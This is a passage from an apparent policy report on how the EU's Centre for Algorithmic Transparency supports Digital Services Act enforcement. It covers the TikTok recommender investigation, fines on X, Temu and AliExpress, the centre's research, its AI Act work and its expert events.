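ECAT cannot open cases or impose fines, but its staff can be involved early. A case can begin with a platform's yearly risk assessment, which Pena expected ECAT's staff to analyse. DG CONNECT also acts on complaints and other outside information. If it has doubts, it usually first sends the company a formal request for information. On 26 November 2025, for example, the Commission sent the clothing retailer Shein its third request, asking for internal documents on how it keeps illegal goods off its site and whether its measures work. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 17 February 2026, according to Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

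At this stage, ECAT's scientists can design a test or examine the company's documents and code. They give their results to the case team, which considers them with the company's answers and any complaints.

If the evidence suggests a breach, the Commission sends the company preliminary findings. The company can read the case file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, which is made up of the national coordinators. The Commission can then adopt a non-compliance decision, with or without a fine, or accept binding commitments from the company.

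After the fine, AliExpress still had to submit an action plan by 20 October 2026, according to the Commission release quoted in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*. The Board then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission another month to decide and set a period for carrying out the plan. Technical advice could be useful again at this stage, since someone has to judge whether a redesigned system reduces the risk.

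The Court of Justice reviews a fine if the company appeals, as AliExpress told DW it planned to do. The court does not impose fines, although Pena implied in the 2023 interview with Periódico Avenida that it does. A temporary block on a platform would need an order from a national court, although Pena also said the Court of Justice might cut off a platform's service in the EU.

### The methods the Commission had in mind

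The 2022 vacancy notice for seconded inspectors is the most detailed public description of how ECAT's staff might examine a platform. The European Commission wanted the inspectors to design practical experiments, which could include comparing test accounts, to gather evidence of how algorithms affect users and society.

The Commission also valued experience in scraping, which means using software to collect large amounts of live data from websites. Scraping is a good way to estimate how common something is, for example how many banned products are on a marketplace. But a scraper collects only what the site shows it, and a platform can show different things to different visitors.

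Inspectors might also review source code and technical documents, including design specifications, audit reports and patent applications. These can show what the engineers wanted a system to do and which signals it uses.

The notice also mentioned occasional travel to the platforms' premises and a preference for candidates who had helped set up digital forensics (recovering and preserving evidence from computers). Inspecting on site makes it harder for a company to choose which records the regulator sees.

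The methods work best together. For example, the Commission found that traders could easily get round AliExpress's product checks by listing goods in the wrong category. Investigators could look for such listings with a scraper, learn from internal documents how the checks use categories, and then submit test listings to see which ones pass. This is only an illustration, as the Commission has not published how it reached that finding.

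### The TikTok case

The Commission has been more open about its work on TikTok's "For You" feed. On 6 November 2026, about three and a half years after ECAT opened, the Commission issued preliminary findings that the feed draws users into "rabbit holes". The more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called this the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major social network's engagement-based recommender system.

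The investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, which meant TikTok could not answer the case by deleting content. One clip of what somebody eats in a day is probably harmless, but hundreds in a row may not be, so the investigators had to study sequences of recommendations rather than single videos.

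They also examined how users could get out of a rabbit hole. The Commission found that TikTok's techniques for varying the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

One official told reporters that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", although at the launch two commissioners had talked of opening the black box and looking under the hood. This is consistent with the DSA, which requires the Commission to establish that the service creates a risk and that the company's countermeasures fall short. It can often do so from the recommendations themselves and from internal data on real users. The code might explain why the feed behaves as it does, which is more useful for designing a remedy. Source-code review may therefore turn out to be less important to ECAT's work than the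 2022 notice implied, but this is only one case.

It is unclear how much of the testing ECAT did. Martin's report does not mention the centre, and DG CONNECT has its own technical staff. Pena Fernández included formal proceedings against TikTok among ECAT's contributions in May 2025, but those proceedings cover several subjects. The centre probably worked on the recommender system, which is its speciality.

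The Commission opened the proceedings on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online. It reached preliminary findings on researchers' access to data in October 2025 and accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency that December. It then reached preliminary findings on addictive design in February 2026 and on minors' accounts in July. It dealt with the rabbit holes last. Showing that a feed traps people takes measurements over time and a view on what counts as harm, whereas it is easy to see that an advertising database lacks a search function. Officials said they had spent two and a half years developing their investigative tools. Technical difficulty therefore probably explains some of the delay, though the Commission may also have been cautious about attacking a business model.

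Officials kept the specific test methods secret so that platforms could not game them. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents outside researchers from checking whether the 20,000 videos were a fair sample, and it may also prevent ECAT from sharing its most useful methods with other researchers. TikTok can inspect and contest the evidence, and the findings are not final.

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision.

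### Decisions and fines

The Commission had concluded several other DSA cases by early December 2026.

| Date | Company | Outcome | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | X | €120 million fine | Misleading blue checkmark, advertising database, researchers' access to public data |
| 5 December 2025 | TikTok | Binding commitments | Advertising database |
| 28 May 2026 | Temu | €200 million fine | Assessment of risks from illegal products |
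| 20 July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million fine | Assessment and reduction of risks from illegal products |
| 30 November 2026 | Meta | Commitments | Reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions |

The three fines total €870 million. The fine on X was the first under the DSA. The Commission opened proceedings on 18 December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*) and imposed the fine almost two years later. The fine probably required little of ECAT's rarer expertise, because users could buy a checkmark without any meaningful identity check, and people who tried to use the advertising database could see its faults. The same proceedings also covered X's recommender systems, but the Commission extended that part in January 2026 instead of concluding it.

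The two fines on marketplaces involved more measurement. The Commission examined how often EU consumers might come across problematic goods on Temu and concluded that the company had greatly underestimated the risk. Temu's 2024 assessment had relied too much on general information about online retail, according to Chris (2026) in *EU verhängt 200-Millionen-Euro-Strafe gegen Temu*, an article on the German technology site ifun.

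AliExpress received the biggest fine yet under the DSA, according to Corder (2026). The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives two main grounds: the company did not properly assess the risk of illegal products spreading and did not take effective measures against it. In the passages that datalawgy quoted, the Commission added that AliExpress used no quantitative metrics in its assessment and paid too little attention to how its recommender and advertising systems could spread such products. The company's system for detecting illegal products also did not work properly.

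Pena Fernández named both marketplaces, along with Meta and TikTok, in a list of proceedings to which ECAT had contributed. This is the best evidence that the centre had a role in the two fines, but Pena Fernández did not describe that role, and the list predates the decisions by a year or more. The Commission's notices on AliExpress and TikTok do not credit ECAT. That is weak evidence against its involvement, because the centre is part of the Commission and the notices refer to the Commission as a whole.

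Some cases seem to rest mostly on documents. On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists public sources, Meta's replies to requests for information, and complaints received from the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators among the evidence. The Commission did not list experiments or a review of code. It also compared Meta's first four yearly risk assessments and argued that the risk Meta had identified remained largely unchanged throughout.

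When the Commission accepts commitments instead of imposing a fine, the remedy can be practical. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) quotes the Commission's technology commissioner as saying that Meta's users would no longer need up to 20 clicks to report illegal content. Action plans that follow a fine can be more technical. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu promised to use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its countermeasures work and to examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods. The Commission accepted this plan in October, and checking the results would be a natural job for ECAT.

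### Research and the rules on data access

By May 2025, the second task had produced 68 peer-reviewed publications with 558 citations, by Pena Fernández's count, and four had won prizes. This is a respectable output for 37 people. It is hard to tell how much of it helped enforcement, because the centre also does research on artificial intelligence in general, including subjects as distant from the DSA as automated driving.

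The DSA research covers bias and discrimination in recommender systems, the effects of social media on minors' mental health, researchers' access to data, and methods for counting a platform's users. The counting method can determine whether the Commission designates a service, as it did with Zalando.

On minors, Pena cited a 2025 JRC study which found that 96% of 15-year-olds in the EU were on social media in 2022 and that 37% spent more than three hours a day on the platforms. Those figures show how common heavy use is, but not whether it causes harm, because unhappy teenagers may also turn to social media more. Researchers would need to follow the same people for years, or change what some of them see, to separate the two explanations. Such research would fulfil the Commission's 2022 promise that ECAT would study the long-term effects of algorithms. The slides listed no project under the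 name of foresight, though it may have been too early for such research, as the centre was two years old when Pena gave the talk.

ECAT has affected the rules more directly by supporting the drafting of three delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a power given to it in the main law. One dealt with researchers' access to platform data, which the July 2022 plan had included among the centre's tasks. ECAT (2024) told its newsletter readers that the team had informed the development of delegated acts over the summer and contributed to investigations. The centre also provided guidance on seven categories of risk and more than 40 risk scenarios for cybersecurity under the DSA.

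Neither Pena nor the newsletter attributed any provision on data access to ECAT, but the subject does call for technical advice. Platforms hold data in forms that outsiders cannot easily describe in a request, and a rule has to let researchers use sensitive records without exposing the people in them.

The DSA separately requires very large platforms to give researchers access to public data, and X was fined partly for breaking this rule. In the action plan that the Commission later accepted, X agreed to give eligible researchers free access, process their applications faster and state in its terms that they may scrape public data.

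### The added work on the AI Act

The task force's slides of July 2022 did not mention the AI Act, the EU law that regulates AI according to the risk it poses. But under that year's vacancy notice, inspectors were already expected to contribute to the JRC's research on trustworthy AI, and the first staff came from the JRC's AI observatory. By 2025 Pena Fernández presented the Act as the second main area of ECAT's policy work, alongside the DSA.

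This work is mostly about definitions and standards. ECAT supported the negotiations on the Act and wrote reports on AI terminology, generative AI and high-risk systems. It also examined how well international standards fit the law, including ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies can use such standards as a practical way to comply. The centre studied applications such as facial recognition to help determine how risky they are and what rules they need. It also supports the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI policy and enforcement.

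The two areas increasingly overlap. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the use of Grok, an AI tool, on X. Pingen reported that the Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions, including the spread of manipulated sexually explicit images, before introducing them. Someone who understands both generative models and recommender systems would be valuable in such a case. However, a small staff now has two laws to support, and work on standards can take time away from investigations.

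Pena's slides include a promise made at the World Economic Forum in 2025 to strengthen the centre's capacities. The slides do not name the speaker, who was probably Pedro Sánchez, the Spanish prime minister. If so, the promise was welcome political support but hardly a commitment, because Spain controls neither the centre's budget nor its recruitment.

### The network of experts

ECAT's third task was to centralise knowledge "across the globe" and share the main findings with member states, researchers, industry, civil society and independent auditors. Under the more modest 2026 description, the centre aims to share knowledge, facilitate discussions and act as a hub for research that uses data obtained under the DSA. The description no longer lists auditors among the groups the centre engages with.

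The centre's events have been small but fairly regular. By March 2025 it had held a hackathon on compliance tools with 45 participants from 20 countries, and roundtables with academics on the protection of minors. It had also partnered with the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, where it ran a session on data access and connected with over 150 researchers. Its newsletter had about 2,000 subscribers.

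ECAT scheduled its third annual research workshop for 25 November 2026 in Seville, with generative AI as the main subject. ECAT (2026) invited research on why platforms are adopting the technology, how it changes what users see and do, and whether it eases or worsens problems such as online addiction. It expected around 90 attendees and planned to accept at most 15 submissions, whose authors would present posters or short talks to researchers and policymakers.

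The call also gave priority to studies that had used the DSA's transparency tools, such as the advertising databases and researchers' access to platform data. Such studies could help enforcement as well as science, because outside researchers may find faults in a platform, or in the tools, that the Commission has missed. Companies could submit work too. The Commission offered to pay for one author's accommodation per accepted submission, but would cover travel only from within the EU, which would make it harder for researchers from poorer countries outside the EU to take part.
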